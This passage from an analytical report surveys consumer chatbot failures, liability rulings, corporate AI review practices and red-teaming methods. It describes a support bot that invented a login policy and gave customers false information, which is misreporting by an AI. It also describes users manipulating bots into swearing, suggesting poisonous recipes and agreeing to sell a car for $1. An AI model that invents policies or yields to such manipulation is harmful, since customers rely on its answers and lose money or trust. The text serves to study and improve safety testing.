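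Instead, NEDA gave Tessa a bigger role. On 31 March 2023, Thompson told the volunteers on NEDA's helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, that it would close and that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to Tessa. She later said these were separate decisions that people had confused. When Tessa went offline, users lost the chatbot as well as the helpline, although NEDA still had a screening tool and a map of other services. Gizmodo reported that about 2,500 people had used Tessa, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them received diet advice.

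A change also seems to have caused the chatbot failure at the parcel delivery firm DPD in January 2024. A customer named Beauchamp could not get the chatbot to find a parcel, so he got it to tell a joke, write a poem about bad automated service, and swear. Fortune (2024) reported that it also called itself useless and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD told the press that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI. DPD did not say whether it or a supplier had made the update, or whether anyone had tested it.

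If DPD's account is right, its years of good experience came before the update and were not evidence about the version Beauchamp used. Rerunning a few dozen old red-team prompts after each change would probably have caught this failure, since asking a chatbot to swear is among the first things a tester tries. Switching off the AI solved DPD's problem, but Beauchamp told ITV that the parcel had still not arrived (Reuters, 2024).

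### Customers who set out to break the bot

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave released the Savey Meal-bot, which turned a list of at least three leftovers into a recipe. Pekic, in *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*, calls the underlying technology "ChatGPT-3", presumably a loose name for one of OpenAI's models. Customers soon entered things that were not food. When the political commentator Liam Hehir entered ammonia and bleach, the bot gave him a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced toxic chloramine gas, and recommended serving it chilled. Other people got recipes for a sandwich with ant poison and a dish with methanol, glue and turpentine.

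Pak'nSave's owner, Foodstuffs, had foreseen this risk and told Newshub (2023) that it had included safeguards during development, including rules against items that are not ingredients. It also required users to confirm that they were at least 18, and warned them in a disclaimer that no human reviewed the recipes, which might not be "suitable for consumption". When Newshub's journalists tried the bot, it mostly failed to recognise what they entered, so either the rules worked some of the time or Foodstuffs had already tightened them.

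A supermarket has a list of every food it sells, and ordinary code could have accepted only items on that list. The product team might have objected that this would exclude some home-grown vegetables and food from other shops, but refusing a good ingredient is harmless. A list of forbidden items is riskier because it lets through any harmful item that it omits.

Hehir thought "you'd have to be a real idiot" to make the drink, and the danger from these recipes was small, because anyone who types bleach into a recipe tool knows it is not food. But the gap they exposed could harm an honest user, such as someone who enters a wild mushroom without knowing it is poisonous. Foodstuffs blamed a small minority for misusing the tool, added warnings and tighter restrictions, and kept it running. The chain's own page, PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), announces the bot's retirement in March 2025,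 after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 recipes.

The chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, became famous in December 2023, when a user persuaded it to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for $1 and to call this "a legally binding offer". The user did not get the car. The dealer got the bot from Fullpath, which supplies hundreds of dealerships and had built its product on ChatGPT. The Autopian could not verify the screenshots, but found the chatbot largely locked down about a day after the reports. It says the dealer then dropped the bot, while Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* says Fullpath shut it down on the dealer's site.

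Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horowitz, defended the product by saying that most people who tried to make it misbehave had failed. That may be true, but it is a poor measure of a public chatbot's safety, because anyone can keep trying and publish only the attempt that works. A car dealership is unlikely to employ anyone who could test a language model, so any such expertise would have been at Fullpath. A fault in Fullpath's standard product could have appeared on hundreds of websites at once.

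### An invented policy at Cursor

Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor, had expertise in AI, but its support bot still gave customers false information. The bot wrote the first reply to support emails. In April 2025, some users were logged out whenever they switched devices, and they wrote to support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the bot, which went by "Sam", replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist.

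The story spread on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, where users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Anysphere traced the logouts to a bug that appeared on slow connections, refunded the developer who raised the issue, and began labelling AI replies in support emails.

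Little is known about how Anysphere had tested the bot, but red teaming alone would probably not have found this failure, because the users were asking a reasonable question rather than attacking the bot. The company had no written answer because its staff did not yet know about the bug. To catch this kind of failure, a tester has to ask about things missing from the company's documents and check that the bot replies that it has no answer or passes the question to a person. The label would have given customers a reason to doubt the wrong answer before they cancelled.

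### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a few hundred Canadian dollars. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website the same day. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and its chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

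Moffatt also phoned Air Canada, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. After weeks of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline made a note to update the chatbot but did not pay the refund.

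Moffatt then claimed $880 at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents, without an oral hearing.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, ruled out the claim. It also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Accounts of the case, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), often present that idea as the airline's own statement, but the wording is Rivers's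 interpretation of the airline's argument.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss by carelessly giving them false information. It has five parts, and he found for Moffatt on each:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading, since it contradicted the airline's actual policy.
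3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not, or to check one against the other.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

The tariff argument failed because Air Canada described the relevant terms but did not supply them.

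The third finding matters most for safety review, but it has the least reasoning behind it. Rivers did not discuss how much testing would have been reasonable, and Air Canada seems to have offered no evidence that it had done any. The ruling leaves room for a company that could show months of careful tests to argue that it had met the standard even though one answer was wrong.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (His calculation contains two addition errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. On his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

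The tribunal never established what technology the chatbot used, and Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information about it. Many accounts still treat the case as one about generative AI, and Goldman lists it among "hallucinating AI chatbots". The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well have used prewritten answers, like the old scripts behind Olive's remarks about its mother, one of which was wrong or out of date. The type of technology made no difference to the result, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

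The ruling also does not bind other courts, though lawyers elsewhere often cite it as an example. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out that it is not a court decision. In a message to fellow legal scholars written within days of the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) considered it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

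### German rulings in 2026

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave a much fuller judgment on 12 May 2026. The defendant was Aesthetify, a German company that offers minor cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors who are also social media personalities with their own reality show (DLA Piper, 2026). In April 2025 someone asked the company's website chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. In answer to two further questions, it credited them with two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Neither doctor has completed any specialist training.

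Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that a contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the two doctors. It also argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously.

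The judges disagreed, reasoning that a company can act through software. They relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a program that assembled contracts without human involvement. Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and had set its limits. After the association complained, the company switched the bot off at once, then added a prompt instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor), and the false answers stopped. The judges took this as proof of the company's control. They did not regard the chatbot as a third party, and they held the company responsible for its contractor too.

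Aesthetify also argued that it should be liable only if it had neglected a duty to check, but the judges thought it would lose under that more lenient rule too. Patients considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have expected the question and recognised that the bot might invent an answer. The correction proved easy, so Aesthetify could reasonably have made it before the chatbot went online.

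This part of the judgment is more relevant to review than anything in *Moffatt*, although it was only a second line of reasoning. It covers questions that a company should expect, in a field where mistakes are serious, and a reviewer could list many of those in an afternoon. That makes it less open to the objection that the judges relied on hindsight, since suppressing one word is easy once somebody has complained about it and no company can predict every question. The judges left open whether the same applies when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, as the buyer of the $1 Tahoe did. The filter is a crude repair, because it presumably also stops the chatbot from naming any doctors at the clinic who really are specialists.

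Aesthetify had to pay €260 for the association's warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. It also risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably repeats the violation. The ruling was not final in June 2026. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) explains that the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new legal questions.

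In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows with search results. Google builds its own model, so it is not a deploying company in the sense used here, but one part of the ruling matters to companies that use other firms' models. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The Hamm judges had dismissed a similar argument, observing that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. A disclaimer like the one on Pak'nSave's recipes may therefore offer little protection in Germany. ASIS International reports that Google will appeal.

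Both rulings concern false statements of fact. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University journal, discusses whether a chatbot can commit a company to a bad bargain under the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a business that lets someone appear entitled to make deals for it can be bound by those deals if the customer reasonably believed they were authorized. The article starts from an unverified, anonymous Reddit post of February 2026 about an AI chat assistant that offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The article argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says. That seems fair for a customer who receives an unusually good but believable discount, and much less so for someone who has coached a bot into selling a new car for a dollar.

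### Whether the sums would pay for more review

In the supermarket example, a proper review took 40 hours. At C$100 an hour (another invented figure), the review would cost C$4,000. A company that considered only damages would have to expect at least five successful claims the size of Moffatt's to justify that cost, and more if the review might miss the fault.

Successful claims are rare because they take so much effort. Moffatt spent 15 months, from the first flight to the order, to recover less than the price of a return ticket, and most people would have given up much sooner. Companies pay damages only to customers who claim, so the total can stay small even when a chatbot misleads many people. If 500 passengers had received the same wrong answer and all had won the same damages, Air Canada would have owed C$325,440, more than almost any amount of testing would have cost.

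The German case avoids this difficulty because a consumer association can sue without finding a customer who lost money. The possible €250,000 fine is a strong reason not to repeat a mistake, but it does less to prevent the first one, for which Aesthetify owed €260 plus legal costs that were probably several times larger. American consumer law can work similarly, as the FTC's referral of its complaint about My AI shows, but that referral has not yet produced a penalty.

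Much larger claims are pending over AI statements that damage someone's reputation. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes two against Google. Wolf River, an American company, seeks between $110 million and $210 million over an accusation in an AI summary, and says it lost contracts, including one worth $150,000. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac seeks $1.5 million because a summary allegedly confused him with a sex offender. Neither has proved the allegations in court. Most shop and airline chatbots have little reason to discuss named people or rival businesses, and a company can reduce this risk at little expense by preventing them from doing so.

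Insurance could encourage companies to test their chatbots more, or less. PYMNTS lists insurers, courts and regulators among those making businesses pay for invented answers. A company whose policy covers chatbot errors has less reason to pay for testing, unless the insurer asks to see the results. If the policy excludes such errors, the company bears the whole loss. Coverage hardly matters for an award as small as Moffatt's C$812, which would probably fall below the deductible.

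The evidence is mixed on whether bad publicity and lost customers cost companies far more than damages do. Cursor users reported cancelling, and its maker, Anysphere, reacted within days. But Anysphere was reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion that month, and investors valued it at $29.3 billion in its November 2025 funding round. The company might have grown faster without the incident, but any lasting damage was too small to see from outside.

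Pak'nSave's figures are also hard to interpret. The Meal-bot produced about 35,000 recipes in its first two months and about 53,000 in the next 19, a fall from roughly 17,500 a month to 2,800. The poison recipes may have put people off, but it is at least as likely that the novelty had worn off and that some of the early recipes came from people trying to get the bot to suggest poison sandwiches.

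The publicity a chatbot failure gets also doesn't reflect how much it harms customers. DPD's swearing chatbot cost customers nothing but became international news within days because the screenshots were funny. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger a wrong answer that cost them several hundred dollars, and the case became widely known only when the tribunal ruled 15 months later. A company that reviews its chatbot mainly to protect its reputation will test whether it swears or sells a car for $1 before testing whether it gets the refund rules right.

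## Published review processes and the staff behind them, 2019 to 2026

Companies publish a good deal about their aims for AI, but much less about how they decide whether a particular feature is safe to release. For example, DPD did not say whether anyone had tested its chatbot after the update that broke it, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

### Principles and procedures

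A company that writes "we test our AI for harm" has stated a principle. To make it a procedure, the company must settle what triggers a review, who decides the outcome, whether that person can stop a launch, what records to keep and what to tell the public. Outsiders can partly check a procedure, for example by asking whether a feature open to under-18s has the signed assessment that the procedure requires.

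The broadest collection of such information is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The researchers gathered annual reports, privacy policies, AI web pages and other public documents from 2,972 companies, about a fifth of them in consumer goods and services, media and telecoms. A language model used these documents to fill in a fixed questionnaire, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The answers give a rough idea of how many companies describe each part of a procedure:

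| Part of a procedure | Closest item in the data | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a review | Any AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Someone to do the work | A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Someone who answers for the result | Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Power to intervene | A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
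| Records | A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

The policies that companies report match safety review only loosely. A human oversight policy, for example, may cover someone who watches a system in use but cannot refuse to release it. Of the companies in the sample, 43.7% publicize an AI strategy and 40% report oversight by a board or committee, but only about 240, or 8%, report both an impact assessment and a human oversight policy. Only one in five companies with an AI strategy reports a policy on sharing data with outside AI suppliers, a more worrying figure for companies that build on other firms' models.

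These figures measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. An article on the findings by Thomson Reuters, the foundation's parent company, states that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the researchers found only that 72% do not report any. Snap wrote five data protection impact assessments for one chatbot and at first declined to show them even to the regulator, so a company like Snap could easily be counted among the 72%. The figures can also overstate what companies do, since a company can advertise its assessments and do them badly.

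Fourteen companies gave the researchers information directly. One of them, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, runs "purple team" tests in which people with different expertise and technical knowledge look for a system's shortcomings. It has held some of these tests in public and set up an extended team with PLATO, an Indigenous-owned software company. In its case study, TELUS does not say which products must go through a test, who decides what to do about the findings, or whether a bad result can delay a release.

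TELUS was much more precise about one risk, that of stereotyped and inaccurate pictures of Indigenous Peoples. After considering it with help from its Indigenous Advisory Council, TELUS publicly committed not to use AI to generate images of Indigenous Peoples. Anyone who finds such an image can show that TELUS broke the rule. The automatic "judges" that Woolworths built for Olive also check something definite, whether a basket stays within the customer's budget, but they assess individual answers and not the decision to launch. Snap has given the fullest account of who made its own launch decision, but only because the ICO was investigating.

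Industry bodies offer help with writing procedures. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 technology companies against the online sexual exploitation of children, has published a list of questions for makers of generative AI products. Potapov, in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, asks whether a company assesses a new capability for misuse "before it ships, or after the first incident", and whether it fixes and retests what its red teams find before deciding on deployment. These are good questions, and a company could turn most of them into rules. None of them asks who can stop a launch. (Potapov recruits members for the coalition, and the article doubles as an invitation to join.)

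### What reviewers said before the chatbots arrived

Interviews with staff help explain how a company can have good principles but weak procedures. The early studies concern "responsible AI", a broad term for work on making AI fair, safe and accountable, and mostly involve models that companies built themselves.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most described employers that acted only when the press or the law forced them to. Some made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were already being prepared for use.

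The researchers then presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups worked out how an imaginary company could improve. One recommendation was to give people at different levels of the company a veto. The volunteers had expertise and were willing to give their own time, but they had no authority to make others wait for them.

More people held official posts by 2023, when *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues) reported on 25 interviews, mostly with ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. The interviewees described colleagues who were friendly and often interested but had a launch date to meet. Product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection would mean rushed changes or a delay. Reviews went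 better when they started while the product was still an idea.

A former engineer told the researchers that no vice-president would support the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Another interviewee left a company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, without the seniority or protection to do so. Frequent reorganisations, during which one intern had three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that reviewers relied on in place of formal power.

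The researchers also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said small teams could not "keep on auditing the entirety of products". He was probably right that they could not review everything, but that is a reason to choose carefully what they review, and he apparently sent them nothing. He added that ethical problems "rarely surface" at his well-managed company, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

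Neither study shows how common these experiences were. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared legal trouble. Frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may have had the most to lose, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Still, two research teams working about three years apart heard the same complaint about authority, which gives it some weight.

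In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They conclude that practitioners now know more about the risks, that the work has become more professional and routine, and that companies use more toolkits and guidelines. Practitioners still often lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often do not fit their product. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject, but they report the failures as plainly as the progress.

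Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment. They provide plenty of evidence about how staff describe their work but very little about whether any particular procedure prevents harm.

### Teams that build on rented models

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, studied people much closer to those who built the supermarket assistant. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on models that they reached through a vendor's service. Their employers ranged from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies and included makers of consumer apps, though others worked in fields such as health care and law.

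Many of these teams relied on "vibe checks", in which people try the product and judge whether the answers seem right. The researchers defend this as reasonable because the software's output varies and its quality depends on context. They mention that Google's NotebookLM team, which had far more expertise than most, found ordinary rating scales inadequate for judging whether an AI-written podcast was entertaining.

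The defence is convincing for humour or tone but much weaker for safety, because an informal trial is unlikely to find a rare and serious failure, such as the nut recipe that appeared in one of every 200 replies in the supermarket example. A team can use vibe checks to decide whether its assistant is pleasant but may still need a large, planned set of tests for allergens.

The "results-actionability gap" of the title occurs when a team has evidence of a problem but cannot turn it into an improvement. Suppose the supermarket's testers find that the assistant keeps suggesting almond cake to a customer with a nut allergy. The cause could be a vague line in the system prompt, a missing part of the conversation, a wrong label in the product database, or the model itself. The supermarket can fix the first three but can only work around the last. If its engineers can't identify the cause, they may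 rewrite the prompt several times without addressing it. More testers would not help much, because the team already knows about the failure.

Large companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. A restaurant chain with two engineers on its chatbot is unlikely to have done better than Microsoft's teams.

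### Counting the reviewers

Surveys have larger samples but rarely measure review capacity directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders that the AI institute ran with the consulting firm McKinsey in several regions, excluding China. The share of organisations without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, and the share with nobody primarily responsible for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%.

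The report's chart shows that the share of organisations giving AI-specific governance roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. The report's highlights instead state that such roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but the chart does not measure how many people work in them. Information security teams still hold primary responsibility most often, at 21% of organisations, followed by risk and compliance teams at 19%. These teams know how to protect data and follow rules, but they may have little experience of how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager.

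The business leaders most often blamed slow progress on gaps in knowledge and training (59%) and a lack of resources (48%). Only 14% blamed a lack of executive support, which was the main complaint of the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. The two groups may both be answering honestly, but it is hard for leaders to see when they are the obstacle. Slightly more leaders said responsible AI policies had brought products to market faster (19%) than slower (16%), which gives little support to the idea that such policies delay products.

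Surveys of specialists have a different bias. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were more than 85% of those that used AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. According to Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*, more than 670 professionals in 45 countries and territories answered the survey in spring 2024, so the figures are already old. "Working on" governance could mean a department of 20 or one lawyer drafting a policy. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that even in this group, 49% said people in their organisation did not understand their AI governance obligations.

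The IAPP's next survey, for its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), had 74 questions and drew more than 600 responses from members. A company with no privacy staff is unlikely to have anyone who would receive such a survey, so the IAPP figures probably overstate how well prepared companies in general are.

Many companies give AI oversight to people who already had another job. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that, among companies reporting an AI governance team or resource, the most common choice was the data protection officer, the person who oversees compliance with privacy law. Privacy teams' resources are therefore relevant, and they seem to be shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, reports that the median privacy team among its respondents shrank from eight people to five in a year. Of the respondents, 47% said their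 technical privacy roles were understaffed, and half expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months.

The drop in the median from eight to five is so large that part of it may come from a change in who answered. If smaller companies took part this time, the median would fall even if no company had cut staff. But a team of five that takes on AI as well as privacy has less time for each task, even if its size hasn't changed.

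None of these sources reports how many features each reviewer has to examine, which is the most important figure. A parent can sometimes find out that an app maker has an AI ethics committee, but not how many features the committee reviewed last year. Companies could publish the number of features per reviewer without revealing trade secrets.

### More code for the same reviewers

AI has helped developers produce software faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are bundles of proposed code changes that colleagues usually check before adding them to the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April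 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up most of the difference with software:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
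| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the number of pull requests grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled, apparently because reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give.

Quality did not drop sharply, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures would also miss most of the harms a safety review looks for, since developers do not reverse a change that made a chatbot give bad advice to a 15-year-old unless somebody notices the advice.

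This company sells to other businesses and puts no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so it may be an extreme case. Code review also differs from safety review, and most code changes need no safety review. But the added changes tended to be new features and bug fixes, so some of the extra work probably reaches safety reviewers too. In the supermarket example, where the team already falls two reviews behind each week, one extra feature a week would make the backlog grow by three reviews a week instead of two. A hurried code reviewer could also easily mistake a new system prompt for a trivial edit, because it may be only a few lines long.

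In a survey of developers described in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent users of generative AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on code reviews. One participant complained that AI-generated code "unfairly puts more onus on code reviewers".

### Letting software do the review

If software can write features faster than people can review them, an obvious answer is to have software review them too. It can check every change, including those that would otherwise get no review, and save people time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average duration of a code review by 23%. That saving is useful, but it would not have been enough to offset the extra reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied. With twice as many reviews per person and 23% less time on each, the average reviewer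 would still need about 54% more hours.

A simple program could have caught some failures, such as Snap marking a "high" risk to children as "accepted" in four DPIAs. Staff have wanted tools like this for years. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed imagined automatic assessments that would feed into a company-wide process and identify risks before a system went live.

Consumer companies could reasonably review their launch forms with the method the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used to read company documents. Their language model could fill in an answer only when the documents stated it explicitly, and it put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field for review. For launch forms, software could find the missing answers and people could judge the doubtful ones.

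The objections are stronger when software makes the judgment. Van der Maden and colleagues note that language models used as judges may have systematic biases, and that someone then has to check the judge. If the judge comes from the same vendor as the model in the product, both may miss the same problems. An automated review of a form also depends on what the product team wrote on it. If the team wrongly states that no children will use the feature, the software may apply its rules correctly and still approve the feature, whereas an experienced reviewer might remember that a third of the last feature's early users were teenagers.

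Automation can also replace the people it was supposed to help. At the company that He and colleagues describe, nearly a third of changes ended up with no human review. That may be fine for a spelling correction, and the company may have chosen well which changes could skip review. But its target, merged pull requests per engineer, did not measure the quality of those choices.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can be approved without human review, set targets for both the coverage and depth of review, and keep track of what people no longer check. For a consumer company, it seems sensible to let software check forms for gaps, rerun old tests after every update and approve minor changes such as a new button colour. Features that involve children, health or money should still go to a person with the authority to refuse them. Software can also block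 a release, but somebody has to choose the threshold. If a product manager can override the block the day before launch, the software is no more able to stop a release than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

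## Red teaming of consumer products, 2023 to 2026: what is tested and how deeply

Launch decisions rest largely on test results, whether a person or a program makes them. Readers can learn little about those results from a company's statement that it "red-teamed" a feature, because the word covers very different amounts of work. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks.

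### Testing the product as well as the model

A vendor tests what its model can produce in general, but a company deploying that model needs to know how its own product will affect its customers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Microsoft team tests both models on their own and finished products. It notes that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' medical records, and that a mistake in a medical summary could do much more harm.

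A product's filters may block an attack that works on the bare model, but the product may also have weaknesses of its own. In one video-processing product, the Microsoft team found an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. As with Olive's old scripts, testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, has also moved from testing models to testing products. In its first public red teaming challenge, launched in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next challenge, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tested applications for data leaks. Such leaks depend heavily on what developers connect to the model, so testing the model alone would miss many of them.

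For the supermarket, this means testing through the app that customers will use, with the real system prompt, the filters switched on and a copy of the product database, because typing the same questions into the vendor's own chat window would test a different product.

### The main forms of testing

Staff exercises are the easiest form of red teaming to arrange. Employees from several departments spend a few hours or days trying to make the feature fail, and developers can start fixing problems the same day. Snap's privacy engineers Arbisser and Calatrava (2023), in *Building Generative AI Products Responsibly at Snap Inc*, recommended experiments before launch and monitoring afterwards, using My AI as a case study. Staff exercises can miss problems because colleagues tend to share assumptions. For example, people who have spent months building a recipe assistant may never think to enter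 bleach as an ingredient.

Hired specialists bring knowledge that the company lacks. Microsoft's team found that a language model could judge whether a reply contained hate speech or explicit sexual content, but was less reliable on specialised subjects such as medicine, so the team brought in experts. Tessa's diet advice is an example of output that needs specialist review, since a general tester might well have approved it.

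In a public bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report faults. Adobe has a bounty tier for AI features, including the assistants in Acrobat and Express, and pays up to $15,000 for the most serious vulnerabilities. Bounties attract many people with different ideas, but they usually start after release and reward only the kinds of fault the company chooses. Adobe presents its programme as security research, so a tester who found an assistant giving bad advice might not qualify.

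Automated tests cover many more cases. A program sends thousands of prepared prompts, varies their wording, and has another program score the replies. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool for this, after it had too many AI products to test entirely by hand. In another example, Goh and colleagues tested two public chatbots with 33,600 harder prompts.

The company then needs to repeat its tests after each change to the model, the system prompt or the filters. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle. Because a fix can create a new risk, they suggest that continual collaboration between attackers and defenders may be more effective than a single round of red teaming.

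### What a clean result proves

If a team holds n independent test conversations and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A team that sees no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

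| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at one million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so a product that passes 2,000 tests may fail much less often. If the team sees one failure in 2,000 tests, the limit rises to about 0.24%, or 2,400 failures a day.

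Reading 2,000 test conversations at three minutes each would also take 100 hours, two and a half times as long as the supermarket's whole 40-hour review. A company will therefore probably use software to score most of them, and the software will miss some failures. If it detects only 80% of failures, 2,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.19%, compared with 0.15% if it detected every failure.

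A random sample also reveals little about a small group of customers. Suppose one conversation in a hundred mentions a nut allergy. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain only about 20 of them, and 20 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. If the product handles a million conversations a day, 10,000 would mention a nut allergy and as many as 1,400 of those could go wrong. If the team ran its 2,000 tests on realistic conversations about nut allergies and saw no failures, the upper limit would fall to 15 failures a day. Both approaches use the same number of tests, so it makes sense to decide which failures matter most before choosing what to test.

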